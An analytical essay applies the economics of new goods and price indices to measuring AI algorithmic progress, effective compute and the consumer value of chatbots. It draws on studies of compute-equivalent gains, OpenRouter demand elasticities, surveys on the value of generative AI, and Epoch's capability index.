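For AI methods, a developer's compute replaces income and a model's score replaces satisfaction. Suppose the old method scores 60C/(C + 1) and the new one 90C/(C + 1), where C is compute. If the developer has 1 unit of compute, the old method scores 30 and the new one 45.

The old method would need 3 units to score 45, so the ratio at the new method's level is 3. The new method needs half a unit to score 30, so the ratio at the old method's level is 2. With 2 units of compute, the old method scores 40 and the new method scores 60. The new method needs 0.8 units to score 40, so the ratio at the old method's level is 2.5. But the old method never reaches 60, so the ratio at the new method's level is infinite.

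| Compute used with each method | Old score | New score | Ratio at the new method's level | Ratio at the old method's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 30 | 45 | 3 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 36 | 54 | 6 | 2.25 |
| 1.9 | 39.3 | 59.0 | 30 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | infinite | 2.5 |
| 10 | 54.5 | 81.8 | infinite | 6.5 |

Between 1.9 and 2 units of compute, the new method's score rises by only one point, but one ratio goes from 30 to infinity because that score has reached the old method's plateau.

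Both ratios are values of the CEG function, which in this example is f(C) = (C + 3)/2, where C is the old method's compute budget. A developer who compares the methods at 1 unit of compute gets a ratio of f(1) = 2 at the old method's level. The old method would need 3 units to reach the new method's level, so the ratio there is f(3) = 3.

The ratio at the old method's level corresponds to the compensating variation. A developer with the new method and 2 units of compute could lose 1.2 units and still score 40. The ratio at the new method's level corresponds to the equivalent variation, since it shows how much compute a developer without the method would need to reach that level.

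Definitions of effective compute usually imply a compute ratio measured at the new method's level of performance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines effective training compute by the extra raw computation needed to reach the same performance without any new algorithms. It puts GPT-4 at 100,000 to a million times the effective compute of GPT-2, released about four years earlier. Actual compute grew about 10,000 times, and the remaining factor of about 80 comes from assuming that methods became three times as efficient each year. That rate gives the same result in both directions of comparison only if the gain is equal at every scale. If the gain grows with scale, GPT-2's methods might need far more than 80 times GPT-4's compute to match GPT-4, and on some tasks they might never match it.

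The two ratios also differ for real methods. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the loss above a common floor of 1.9 as 39.7 · C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and 86.2 · C^(−0.093) for the modern Transformer. Extended to 10^22 FLOP, these curves give 1.33 for the LSTM and 0.78 for the Transformer. The LSTM would need about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP to match the Transformer's loss at 10^22 FLOP, a ratio of about 3,250. The Transformer would need about 3 × 10^19 FLOP to match the LSTM's, a ratio of about 340. The published coefficients are rounded, so the larger ratio could be off by a factor of about two, and extrapolating from small experiments adds much more uncertainty.

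Gundlach and colleagues' total of 3,360 covers more innovations and assumes a slightly larger budget, so its closeness to 3,250 is a coincidence. But it too seems to be a ratio at the new method's level of performance. They attribute a factor of 1,309 to the move from the LSTM to an early Transformer with a good balance of model size and data. At their budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the fitted curves for those two designs give a ratio of about 1,400 at the Transformer's level and about 230 at the LSTM's. The total would therefore overstate, several times over, the compute saved by a developer satisfied with an LSTM's performance.

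The ratio at the old method's level has a ceiling, just as the compensating variation cannot exceed the buyer's income. A method can't save more compute than the developer was using, and every method needs some. No method could train a general AI with the compute that GPT-4 uses to produce one token, for example. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* guesses that once AI can automate AI research, there will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of progress left, measured as more capability from the same compute. Because of the ceiling on compute savings, the paper says the room for progress could be much smaller if measured as the same capability from less compute.

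The right direction of comparison depends on the question. A regulator who has capped training compute may want to know how far below the cap a developer can now train a model that matches last year's most dangerous one, and so needs the ratio at the old level of capability. Someone who asks whether a rival without the new method could catch up by buying more chips needs the ratio at the new level. An infinite ratio is a useful answer there, because it means that no number of chips would be enough.

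### An argument about "infinite" effective compute

The same paper led to an argument about this on the Effective Altruism Forum. Forethought had written that fitting 30 years of AI progress into one year would require either efficiency gains of 30 orders of magnitude or a new paradigm that brought enormous progress without much more effective compute. A reader found the second possibility confusing. Effective compute is the compute that the old paradigm would need to match the new performance, so any gain in capability should count as an increase. The reader wondered whether Forethought meant that the increase would be infinite because no amount of old-paradigm compute would be enough.

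The reply was that the size of the increase depends on the paradigm used to measure it. Measured in the old paradigm, effective compute could grow by more than ten orders of magnitude. But if each doubling of compute in the new paradigm adds as much capability as a thousandfold increase does today, the same progress measured in the new paradigm might be only a couple of orders of magnitude. On that assumption, ten orders of magnitude in the old paradigm equal about 3.3 doublings in the new one, or a factor of about ten.

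The reply explains how one advance can look both huge and modest, but it does not cover the reader's case of an infinite increase. In its example, the old paradigm could match the new performance with enough compute. If the old paradigm instead levels off below that performance, the increase is infinite when measured against the old paradigm, but may still be small when measured against the new one.

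Gundlach and colleagues show that the choice of reference also affects measured rates of progress. In their example, developers train mixture-of-experts Transformers with more compute each year but don't change the method. These models become about 63 per cent more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at an assumed factor of 2, so measured progress against that reference is zero. A forecaster who extrapolated the 63 per cent would be predicting that LSTMs will fall further behind, which is of little interest to anyone who already uses Transformers.

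### Where compute differs from income and scores from satisfaction

Economists can calculate both variations without deciding how to number satisfaction. If every level of satisfaction in the earlier example were squared, the buyer would make the same choices, and the variations would still be 1 dollar and infinite. The compute ratios likewise do not depend on the scale of a test, because squaring every score does not change the compute at which the two methods match.

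An analyst who measures progress in points loses this advantage. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also measures algorithmic progress as the rise in capability at a fixed compute budget. This measure stays finite when the old method plateaus. In the example above, the new method adds 15 points at 1 unit of compute and 20 points at 2 units. But it multiplies the old score by 1.5 at both budgets, so whether it helps more at the larger one depends on whether the analyst subtracts or divides. Neither calculation measures how much better off anyone is. An extra 20 points could make a medical model safe to use or come from trivia questions that none of its users would ask.

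A score is at best evidence of the buyer's satisfaction, which is by definition what the buyer wants. The Transformer's ratios of 3,250 and 340 concern pretraining loss, which, as Forethought remarks, nobody cares about for its own sake. Two models with the same loss can differ in what they can do for a user.

Buyers also differ in how much of a score they can use. Suppose three developers each have 2 units of compute and can get the new method only by giving up some of them. A developer that finds every extra point useful would give up as much as 1.2 units, because the remaining 0.8 are enough for the 40 points it already had. A developer that can sell a model only if it scores at least 50 would give up no more than 0.75 units, because it needs the other 1.25 to reach 50. A developer that needs a score of 60 could give up none, because it needs all 2 units to reach 60. Yet this third developer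 may value the method most and be willing to give up money or staff for it. The multipliers are the same for all three, and even the compensating variation in compute does not reliably show how much each developer wants the method.

Compute is also an awkward kind of income because a developer trains a model once, however many people use it, whereas a household pays the same price for phone service whether or not its neighbours subscribe. If training takes 10^25 FLOP and users then ask for 10 billion repairs, each repair carries 10^15 FLOP of training compute. With only a million repairs, each carries 10^19. Training compute per repair, the counterpart of a price, therefore depends on how many people want the ability, so an analyst can't calculate it from the training run alone.

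Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* tries to translate effective compute into things that people might value directly. It guesses that once AI matches the best human experts, each tenfold increase would allow three times as many copies of a model, running 1.25 times as fast, and would move the model up twentyfold in the ranking of human professionals, for instance from 1,000th best to 50th best. The post is explicitly speculative and relies partly on comparisons such as that between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human exams. An analyst who accepted these guesses would still need to know what copies, speed and quality are worth to a particular buyer.

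The post also faces a version of the missing comparison. It considers measuring the quality of models better than any human by the number of Earths one would have to search to find an equally good person. But it suggests that no number of Earths might be enough for the best Go program that developers could build today. The post instead counts standard deviations above the average professional. This measure stays finite because it assumes that ability follows a bell curve far beyond the range of real people.

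## Estimating what buyers would give up for the ability

After choosing the good, the buyer and the direction of comparison, an analyst still has to estimate how much the buyer would give up for the good. The analyst can use purchases if prices vary enough to reveal how buyers respond. Experiments that offer people money to go without something can also work, if people's answers match what they would actually do. Developers' choices between keeping a method and having more compute would also be evidence, if anyone recorded them.

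### Purchases of language models

Companies and software developers usually buy access to language models by the token. Many use OpenRouter, a platform that offers hundreds of models through one connection and publishes each model's price and usage. Most public evidence on demand comes from there. According to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), OpenRouter handles about 2 per cent of the tokens processed worldwide.

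The simplest approach compares the prices of different models with how much people use them. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that models priced 10 per cent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, which would be an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. But better models tend to cost more and attract more users, so this comparison hides much of the effect of price.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by comparing companies that sell access to the same model. Anyone may run a model whose developer has published its weights, and more than 20 companies host some of these open models at different prices. They used day-to-day price differences between hosts to estimate an own-price elasticity of 1.11, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. Some of this response may come from OpenRouter's software,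 which factors in price when users let the platform choose the host.

The estimate measures how readily buyers switch between sellers of the same ability, so it cannot show how they would replace an ability that only one model has. It is also surprisingly low for identical products, given that Feenstra obtained values of 25 and 40 for gold and silver bullion. By Hausman's margin formula, a profit-maximising host facing an elasticity of 1.11 would keep about 90 per cent of its price as margin, which is hard to believe with so many competitors. The estimate may be low because buyers are slow to react. Demirer and colleagues describe it as short-run and note that firms may take time to decide how much to use language models.

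Closed models, which only the developer and its partners can sell, provide even less price variation for estimating demand. Weighted by use, their prices changed in 0.9 per cent of weekly observations, compared with 10.5 per cent for open models. Yet Aubakirova and colleagues find that the best-performing models are closed, so a new ability is likely to appear first in models whose prices rarely change.

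Lisk (2026) faced this difficulty in a student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, which covered 53 models over 27 weeks. Only about 0.02 per cent of the price variation in his data came from changes in individual models' prices over time. He therefore combined the models into 20 products by company and tier, such as one company's flagship models. Changes in each product's average price then accounted for 23 per cent of the variation, but part of this reflects demand, because a product's average price also falls when its users move to a cheaper model within it.

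His average own-price elasticity was 0.78 when he assumed that the whole market was twice the use he observed, and 1.10 when he assumed it was 1.5 times. At an elasticity below 1, a seller could raise its price, sell less and earn more, so 0.78 is unlikely to describe long-run demand. His finding on switching is more reliable. A price change moved users between two open products, or between two closed ones, about 15 times as strongly as between an open and a closed one.

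Lisk also reports a parameter σ of 0.78, but it measures how closely products in the same group compete, not the elasticity of substitution. An analyst who mistook it for that elasticity would conclude that every new ability is infinitely valuable.

Launches of new models give a rougher idea of which models buyers substitute for one another. When Anthropic released new versions of its Claude Sonnet model, Demirer and colleagues found that use of earlier Sonnet models fell, while use of other companies' models fell little. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became popular without an immediate drop in the use of other models. These two models may have made new uses possible, or a large customer may have happened to join OpenRouter at the time.

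The number of models a buyer uses is also hard to interpret. Borri and colleagues report that the average OpenRouter account uses more than five. Demirer and colleagues found that slightly more than half of firms on Microsoft's Azure platform used only one model in a given month, and most of the others put over 90 per cent of their use into one. A firm might use two models because either can do the job, which suggests a high σ, or because each does something the other can't, which suggests a low one.

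Loyalty is ambiguous in the same way. About 40 per cent of the earliest users of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet were still active five months later, a much higher share than among later users. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these models were the first to solve certain tasks, and that users then built their systems around them. They could not check this because they could not see what users asked the models to do. If they are right, a low elasticity some months after launch partly reflects the cost of rebuilding those systems, even if an older method has become an adequate substitute.

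The price per token may also differ from the price of the ability. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, allow for answers growing about 2.2 times longer each year. Because longer answers use more tokens, fixing a piece of code can cost more even as tokens become cheaper.

These studies therefore do not estimate σ for the choice between an old ability and a new one. To do so, economists would need data on what buyers use each model for, and variation in the price of models with the ability relative to those without it.

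### Paying people to go without

An experiment can offer people a choice that the market doesn't. *Experimental Economics and the New Commodities Problem* (Diewert, Fox and Schreyer, 2019) shows how to derive a reservation price from such a choice. Suppose the household that buys 12 months of phone service at 10 dollars a month would give up the service for a year in return for 60 dollars. Since it would also save the 120 dollars it now pays, it needs 180 dollars more to spend on other things. That averages 15 dollars for each month of service, which is the compensation price.

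The last month the household buys is worth 10 dollars to it, because it would buy more if another month were worth more than the price. If the value of a month falls steadily from the first to the last, the average of those two values is 15 dollars, so the first month must be worth 20. In general,

reservation price ≈ 2 × compensation price − market price.

This gives the same 20 dollars as extending the household's demand curve did earlier, but it uses one answer instead of price data. If other prices rose by 3 per cent over the year, dividing by 1.03 gives last year's reservation price, 19.42 dollars. The formula also works for a free service, where the reservation price is twice the compensation price.

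Assuming that value falls steadily is the same as assuming a straight demand curve, and it has the same weakness. Diewert and colleagues note that doubling the compensation price may give too low a figure for a novel digital product with few substitutes. Their method for moving the reservation price back a year also assumes that a household with twice the income would buy twice as much of everything. Under that assumption, the reservation price does not depend on income, unlike in the previous section's example.

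In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis ask large numbers of people online whether they would give up services such as Facebook for a set period in return for money. In the strictest experiments, some participants actually lose the service and receive the payment, which gives everyone a reason to answer truthfully. Larger surveys usually rely on hypothetical offers.

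### How much American users value chatbots

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users of generative AI whether they would give up all such tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for one month. Each person received a single hypothetical offer of $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500. Plotting the share who refused each amount gives a demand curve.

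| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Average compensation ($ a month) | 98.00 | 124.50 |
| Median compensation ($ a month) | 3.39 | 11.48 |
| Estimated US users aged 18 to 64 (millions) | 98.8 | 115.3 |
| Consumer surplus ($ billion a year) | 116 | 172 |

The last row is the average compensation multiplied by the number of users and by 12. This is a surplus because people who give up a paid tool also stop paying for it, and they presumably allow for that saving in their answers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives a later estimate of $183 billion for July 2026, based on about 2,000 people. The number of users had grown since March, but the average value per user had fallen slightly. Collis had estimated the surplus at $97 billion for 2024.

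The respondents came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid surveys, and matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. In March 2026, 44 per cent of them used AI frequently, 49 per cent used it for work and 26 per cent had access to a paid subscription. People who take online surveys may be more at ease with technology than other users, and a sample that matches the whole population may not match the people who use AI.

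The gap between average and median means that a minority of users account for most of the total, and the size of their contribution depends on where the survey stops. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a curve in which the share of users refusing p dollars is

1/(1 + (p/m)^β),

where m is the median and β measures how fast refusals fall as offers rise. They then added up the area under the curve as far as 500 dollars, the highest offer. Their published average and median for March 2026 imply that β is about 0.4. When β is 1 or less, the area has no limit, just as the surplus from phone service had none at a low elasticity. On the same curve, stopping at 1,000 dollars would raise the annual surplus from $172 billion to about $280 billion, and stopping at 5,000 would raise it to about $800 billion.

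Those larger totals are probably too high, because the curve implies that 17 or 18 per cent of users would refuse 500 dollars, whereas only 12 per cent of respondents did. But a curve drawn through the median and that 12 per cent point has a β of about 0.5, so the area under it is also infinite. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rightly call their limit of 500 dollars conservative, but their estimate is finite only because of it.

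The surveys value all AI tools together, compared with having none. An experimenter could value a new ability by paying people to go back to last year's models for a month. Someone who would need 100 dollars to give up chatbots altogether might accept 5 dollars to use the older models. No published survey appears to include this comparison.

### Compensation and willingness to pay

People often demand far more to give something up than they would pay to keep it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat this as well established. Because their respondents already have the tools, they ask how much compensation respondents would need to give them up. Asking what respondents would pay to keep the tools can produce a very different estimate.

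The gap between the compensating and equivalent variations is part of the explanation, because income limits what a person can pay for a product but not what they can demand for giving it up. The two amounts are close when another product does nearly the same job, because the person then needs only enough money to buy the substitute.

The gap can widen further because many people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Some respondents may also refuse an offer because they dislike the idea or don't believe they would be paid.

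Income can hardly matter for the typical chatbot user, because 11 dollars a month is a tiny part of an American salary. It could matter a lot for a freelance programmer who would lose clients without AI. The programmer might be able to pay only a few hundred dollars a month for the tools but demand several thousand to go without them. An experimenter can measure the difference by asking one group what they would pay for the tools and another what they would accept to go without them.

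### A laboratory's choice between a method and more compute

A laboratory that trains models could value a method directly in compute. Suppose it has 100 units of compute and earns 60 million dollars a year with the old method, and each doubling of compute would add 10 million. The new method lets its models repair code and adds 40 million. Without the method, the laboratory would need four doublings, or 1,600 units, to earn the same 100 million. With the method, it could cut its compute to 6.25 units and still earn 60 million.

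The laboratory would therefore give up the method only in exchange for at least 16 times as much compute, even though models trained with the old method cannot repair code with 1,600 units of compute or any other amount. The extra compute makes up for the lost income by improving other products. If buyers would spend no more than 90 million dollars on those products, no amount of compute would be enough.

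Nobody appears to have published data on choices like this. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) covers part of the calculation. In its model, the price a developer can charge per token rises with quality and falls with the number of tokens sold, but the demand curve is assumed. Outsiders know little even about how laboratories use the compute they have. Korinek and McKelvey found so few data on the split between training models and running them that they assumed an even split.

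Researchers could ask a laboratory's staff whether they would prefer to keep a method or have 2, 10 or 100 times as much compute without it. The answers would be as hypothetical as those in the chatbot surveys, and staff might have reasons to exaggerate. A team asking for a larger budget, for example, might overstate what compute can do.

### A new ability that takes a fifth of AI spending

Without a measured σ, an analyst can still calculate what different values would imply. Suppose a company spends 1,000 dollars a month on AI services, including 200 on code repair, which no service offered last year. If the prices of the other services have not changed, the new ability multiplies the company's price index by 0.8^(1/(σ−1)) under Feenstra's formula.

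| σ | Price index | Budget multiple needed without the ability | Own-price elasticity | Straight-line surplus (% of AI spending) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.894 | 1.12 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 1.25 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.328 | 3.05 | 1.16 | 8.6 |

If σ is 3, the index of 0.894 means that the company would be as well off with 894 dollars now as it was with 1,000 before code repair existed, so it would pay up to 106 dollars a month to keep the ability. The multiple of 1.12 (the inverse of the index) means that without the ability the company would need 1,118 dollars to be as well off as it is with 1,000 now, so it would demand 118 dollars a month to give it up. If σ is 1.2, it would pay up to 672 dollars but demand 2,052.

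The last column uses Hausman's straight line instead of the CES curve. The elasticity in the fourth column is 1 + (σ − 1) × 0.8, because the ability takes 20 per cent of the budget. At a σ of 3, the elasticity is 2.6, and half of 200 dollars divided by 2.6 is 38 dollars, or 3.8 per cent of AI spending. This is the surplus if the company would stop buying repairs soon after their price rose above what it has paid so far. The CES figure is about three times the straight-line figure at a σ of 3 and about 24 times at a σ of 1.2. Nearly all of the CES figure at 1.2 therefore depends on purchases at prices that nobody has charged.

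The published elasticities cannot narrow this range. Using Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of 1.11 as σ gives a budget multiple of 7.6. The upper end of their interval gives 1.5, and the lower end gives an infinite multiple because it is below 1.

The calculation also assumes that only other AI services can replace code repair. Suppose the company could hire programmers as well, and repairs take 2 per cent of its whole software budget of 10,000 dollars. With the same σ of 3, the company would demand 102 dollars to give up the ability instead of 118. With a σ of 1.2, it would demand 1,063 dollars instead of 2,052.

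None of these figures is a compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute the old method would need to match the new one. A company with last year's models and 1.12 times its budget still can't repair code with AI, but it can buy enough of other services to be as well off as it would have been with repairs. If services cost the same per unit of compute, the larger budget would buy 1.12 times as much compute for running models, not for training them.

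The figures can also change while the method stays the same. If competition halved the price of repairs, with σ at 3 the company would spend half of its AI budget on them, and the budget multiple would rise from 1.12 to 1.41. The training method, its models' test scores and any compute multiplier would be unchanged.

### When demand gives the wrong value

Nobody buys an ability that a laboratory has not released or uses only for its own research, so its share of spending is zero. The formula then gives a budget multiple of exactly 1, as if the ability were worthless. An analyst can recognise this problem when an ability appears in test results but not in sales. A survey could ask people what the ability is worth to them, but they would be valuing something they have never used. Free services have a milder version of this problem, because people use them without any spending to record.

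Attributing sales to methods is difficult too. One training method may improve code repair, translation and mathematics, and a customer may pay for all three with one subscription. An ability may also depend on two methods. If removing either one would end code repair, the calculation with σ at 3 values each at the full 118 dollars. Together they seem to be worth 236 dollars, although losing both would cost the company only 118. If the values of separate methods add up to more than the value of the product, that is a sign of this double counting.

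Demand also shifts as users learn what a tool can do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a median compensation of 52 cents in a sample of 502 people in December 2024, and 11.48 dollars 15 months later. The models improved over the same period, so the surveys cannot separate the effect of learning from that of better technology. If the value of an ability changes while the model stays the same, the change must come from users or their alternatives. Feenstra's practice of waiting until demand settles helps only if some version of the product stays on sale long enough, and Demirer and colleagues found that leading models usually keep their position for only a few months.

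Harm to other people is harder to detect because it isn't reflected in what buyers pay. Suppose criminals spend 200 of their 1,000 dollars a month on a new ability to find weaknesses in companies' software. With σ at 3, the formula gives a gain of 118 dollars even if the victims lose a million. An analyst would have to estimate the losses separately, perhaps from insurance claims, and subtract them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out effects on others, good or bad, and give changes in the rate of scientific discovery as an example.

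Compensation surveys can miss such effects even when everyone affected is a user, because each respondent imagines being the only one to give up AI. A student might demand 100 dollars to give up a chatbot that all her classmates use, yet prefer that nobody in the class had one.

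## Entering a new ability in an index over time

A price index can miss the gains from a new good in two ways. Statisticians may add the good years late, after most of its early price fall. When they add it, they usually start from its current price, so the index never shows any gain from its arrival. Measures of AI progress that track one level of ability over time have the same gaps, and so do most price indices for AI services.

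### Mobile phones in the US index

American companies began selling mobile phone service in 1983, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not add it to the Consumer Price Index until 1998. By the end of 1997, Americans were using about 55 million mobile phones. They spent about $24 billion a year on the service, according to NBER's *Ignoring Cell Phones Biases CPI Upward*, and mobile revenue was about a third of long-distance revenue.

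In *Cellular Telephone, New Products, and the CPI*, Hausman (1999) estimated that the omission made the Bureau's index of telecommunications prices rise 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points a year too fast. If the upper figure is right, prices fell by 0.8 per cent a year instead of rising by the official 1.1 per cent. An earlier version of the study put the error at 2.3 points, which Korinek and McKelvey still quote.

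To separate the effect of late entry from the effect of starting at the current price, suppose phone service launches at 10 dollars a month and becomes cheaper over the next three years. Before the launch, the household in the earlier examples had a reservation price of 20 dollars.

| Year on sale | Price ($ a month) | Change in the index if phones enter in year 1 | Change in the index if phones enter in year 4 |
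|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 20 (reservation price) | | |
| 1 | 10 | none | none |
| 2 | 8 | −20% | none |
| 3 | 6 | −25% | none |
| 4 | 5 | −17% | none |
| 5 | 5 | none | none |

The changes are for the phone component of the index. An agency that adds phones at once records their price halving from 10 to 5 dollars, while one that waits until the fourth year records no fall. Neither records the fall from 20 to 10 dollars that came with the launch, and adding goods sooner would not change that.

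The launch does not affect the index because statisticians usually add new items by splicing. In one month, they collect prices for both the old sample of goods and the new one. They measure price changes up to that month with the old sample and later changes with the new one, and they join the two series so that the index does not jump. If the old basket costs 400 dollars in that month and the new basket, which includes phone service, costs 460, the extra 60 dollars does not change the index. If the new basket costs 455 dollars a month later, the index falls by 1.1 per cent.

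When a new product replaces an old one, splicing assumes that any difference in price exactly matches the difference in quality. Hausman gives the example of Windows 95, which replaced MS-DOS and Windows 3.1 in the index without any adjustment for quality. Most people who bought it could have kept buying the older pair, often for less, so they presumably thought the improvement was worth more than the extra cost. Similarly, when the Bureau replaced a department store in its sample with a discount store selling the same good, it assumed that worse service accounted for the lower price.

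Economists have also worried about the error from ignoring substitution, when people buy less of what becomes more expensive, but it is usually much smaller than the error from leaving out a new good. If the price of phone service rises from 10 to 11 dollars, the household cuts its purchases from 12 months to 10.8. An index with a fixed basket counts a loss of 12 dollars, which is 60 cents more than the true loss of 11.40 dollars. Leaving out the arrival of phone service causes an error of 60 dollars.

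### The Boskin Commission's estimate

In 1996, the Boskin Commission estimated the total of such errors in the Consumer Price Index. According to the IMF (1997), the commission concluded that the index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points in 1996 and by slightly more in each of the previous 20 years. Official inflation in 1996 was 2.9 per cent, so the true rate may have been about 1.8 per cent. An error of 1.1 points every year for 20 years makes the measured price level about 24 per cent too high.

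The commission attributed the largest part, 0.6 points, to quality change and new goods. Critics objected mainly that this figure rested on judgement, because for many kinds of product the commission had not measured the quality changes that the Bureau had missed. They also pointed out that the Bureau already adjusted many prices for quality.

Later researchers looked for evidence that did not require a judgement about each product. Dora Costa and Bruce Hamilton compared similar households from different years that had the same real income according to official figures. Richer households tend to spend a smaller share of their income on food. If the later households spent a smaller share than the earlier ones, official inflation was probably too high and had understated their real income. Both estimated the error at about 1.6 percentage points a year between 1972 and 1994.

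That supports the commission's view that the index rose too fast, but it does not settle the dispute over new goods. Hausman argues that the method accounts for substitution and cheaper shops but not for new goods or better quality, so he thinks 1.6 is too low. Mark Bils and Peter Klenow estimated an error of 2.2 points a year from quality alone, for products that made up over 80 per cent of spending on consumer durables. They used constant-elasticity demand, which Hausman thinks may have made their estimate too high.

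### Forty-four times less compute than AlexNet

AlexNet, a neural network that labels photographs, set off the modern wave of interest in such networks in 2012. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, asked how much less compute later designs needed to match its accuracy. They set the target at 79.1 per cent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and treated an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. They trained each later network until it reached the target and counted the operations this took.

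By 2019, the most efficient design, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations. The compute needed halved about every 16 months. They calculated that Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient over the same period.

The figure depends heavily on the exact target. AlexNet trained for 90 passes but had reached 78.8 per cent after 62. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold if its developers had stopped there.

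More important for a new ability, the series starts at AlexNet's level of performance. No earlier system had done as well, so there is no compute figure for older methods at that level. Hernandez and Brown count AlexNet as 1 and measure every later network against it, just as a statistician adds phones to an index at 10 dollars and follows the price from there. They acknowledge that the 44-fold figure may therefore greatly understate progress in image recognition.

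Hernandez and Brown offer a thought experiment about the missing part, using AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. They guess that a scaled-up version of DQN, an earlier game-playing system, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute or more to match it. If the comparison goes further back, to searching through every possibility, the ratio becomes astronomical. They suggest that new capabilities might represent a gain of 100 times or more, but they infer this from such examples and did not measure it.

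Their estimate of effective compute leaves out the gain from new capabilities. They define effective compute as the compute that 2012 methods would need to match 2018 systems, which is a comparison at the new methods' level of performance. But for the efficiency gain they use a factor of 25, the reduction by 2018 in the compute needed to match AlexNet. Multiplying this by the 300,000-fold growth in actual compute gives 7.5 million. If new capabilities had added a further factor of 100, the total would be 750 million.

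VGG-11, another image network in the study, ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed more compute to reach every accuracy level that AlexNet also reached. A comparison only at AlexNet's level makes the switch to VGG-11 look like a step backwards, with a gain below 1, and misses VGG-11's higher final accuracy. At that higher accuracy, AlexNet has no compute figure because it did not reach that level in the study.

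For such cases, Hernandez and Brown recommend graphing performance against training compute for each method, because some ratios are too large to mean much. A reader can see where the curves cross and where one of them stops. The graph also shows which budgets researchers have tested, though not how a method would perform at an untested budget.

A time limit can give an index a finite value by accident, as happened in an older benchmark of optimisation software. Its designer, the chief executive of a company that sold such software, timed successive programs on 1,892 problems and stopped any search that reached 30,000 seconds. If a program had not found the best solution by then, he recorded its time as 30,000 seconds, so the speed-up was finite even for problems that the oldest programs might never have solved. Hernandez and Brown note that the limit makes older, weaker programs look better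 than they were, so the measured gain of a doubling every 13 months is probably too low. An analyst who records a failed AI method's full compute budget as the compute it needed does the same thing, and should report the ratio as a minimum.

### How Epoch's capability index avoids infinity

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes a different approach. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, which Epoch AI also uses, with different units, for its Capabilities Index. The model's expected score on a test is

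score = 1/(1 + e^(−a · (capability − difficulty))).

Each test has its own difficulty and value of a, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty is expected to score 50 per cent. The scale can separate two models that both score zero on a hard test if their scores differ on easier ones.

Nothing in this formula involves compute. To convert capability into compute, the paper adds the assumption that, for a given method,

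capability = b + k · log F,

where F is training compute, log is the natural logarithm, b measures the quality of the method and k measures how much extra compute helps. If one model is d units more capable than another, the older method needs e^(d/k) times as much compute to close the gap. That number is finite for any d, because a straight line in log F eventually reaches every level.

The paper estimates k from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. On its scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting has 2.65. The last column below applies the formula to that gap of 1.05 to give the multiple of GPT-4's compute that GPT-4's method would need to match GPT-5.

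| Family used to estimate k | k | Efficiency gain per year | Compute multiple from GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 340 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 190 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 6,300 |

Because the published values of k are rounded, the last multiple could be from about 4,400 to 9,200. Using the average k of 0.168, the paper's central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 a year, with a range of 1 to 50. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 figures but found no strong reason to leave them out.

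None of these multiples is evidence that GPT-4's method could match GPT-5. For example, the invented method from the start of this report scores 60·(1 − 1/C) with C units of compute, so it scores 30 with 2 units and 50 with 6. With compute on a log scale, a straight line through those two points predicts a score of 80 with about 31 units. The new method needs 5 units, so the analyst would report a ratio of about 6, even though the old method can never score above 60.

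A wholly new ability causes a further problem for the capability scale. Suppose every earlier model scores zero on a code-repair test and one new model scores 80 per cent. The analyst has to estimate the test's difficulty and sharpness from these same scores, which fit either a small lead in capability on a very sharp test or a large lead on a less sharp one. The size of the lead therefore has to be estimated almost entirely from the other 37 tests. If the new model does only slightly better on those, the index shows a slight improvement.

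The paper acknowledges that one number cannot describe everything a model can do. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on a test involving images. It also says a new method might change k as well as b, which would make the efficiency gain depend on the amount of compute, but there was too little data to check this.

### Measuring against LSTMs or against last year's method

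A compute index also needs a reference method, much as a price index needs a base year. Gundlach and colleagues find that the same series of Transformers gains about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs but nothing when measured against dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token.

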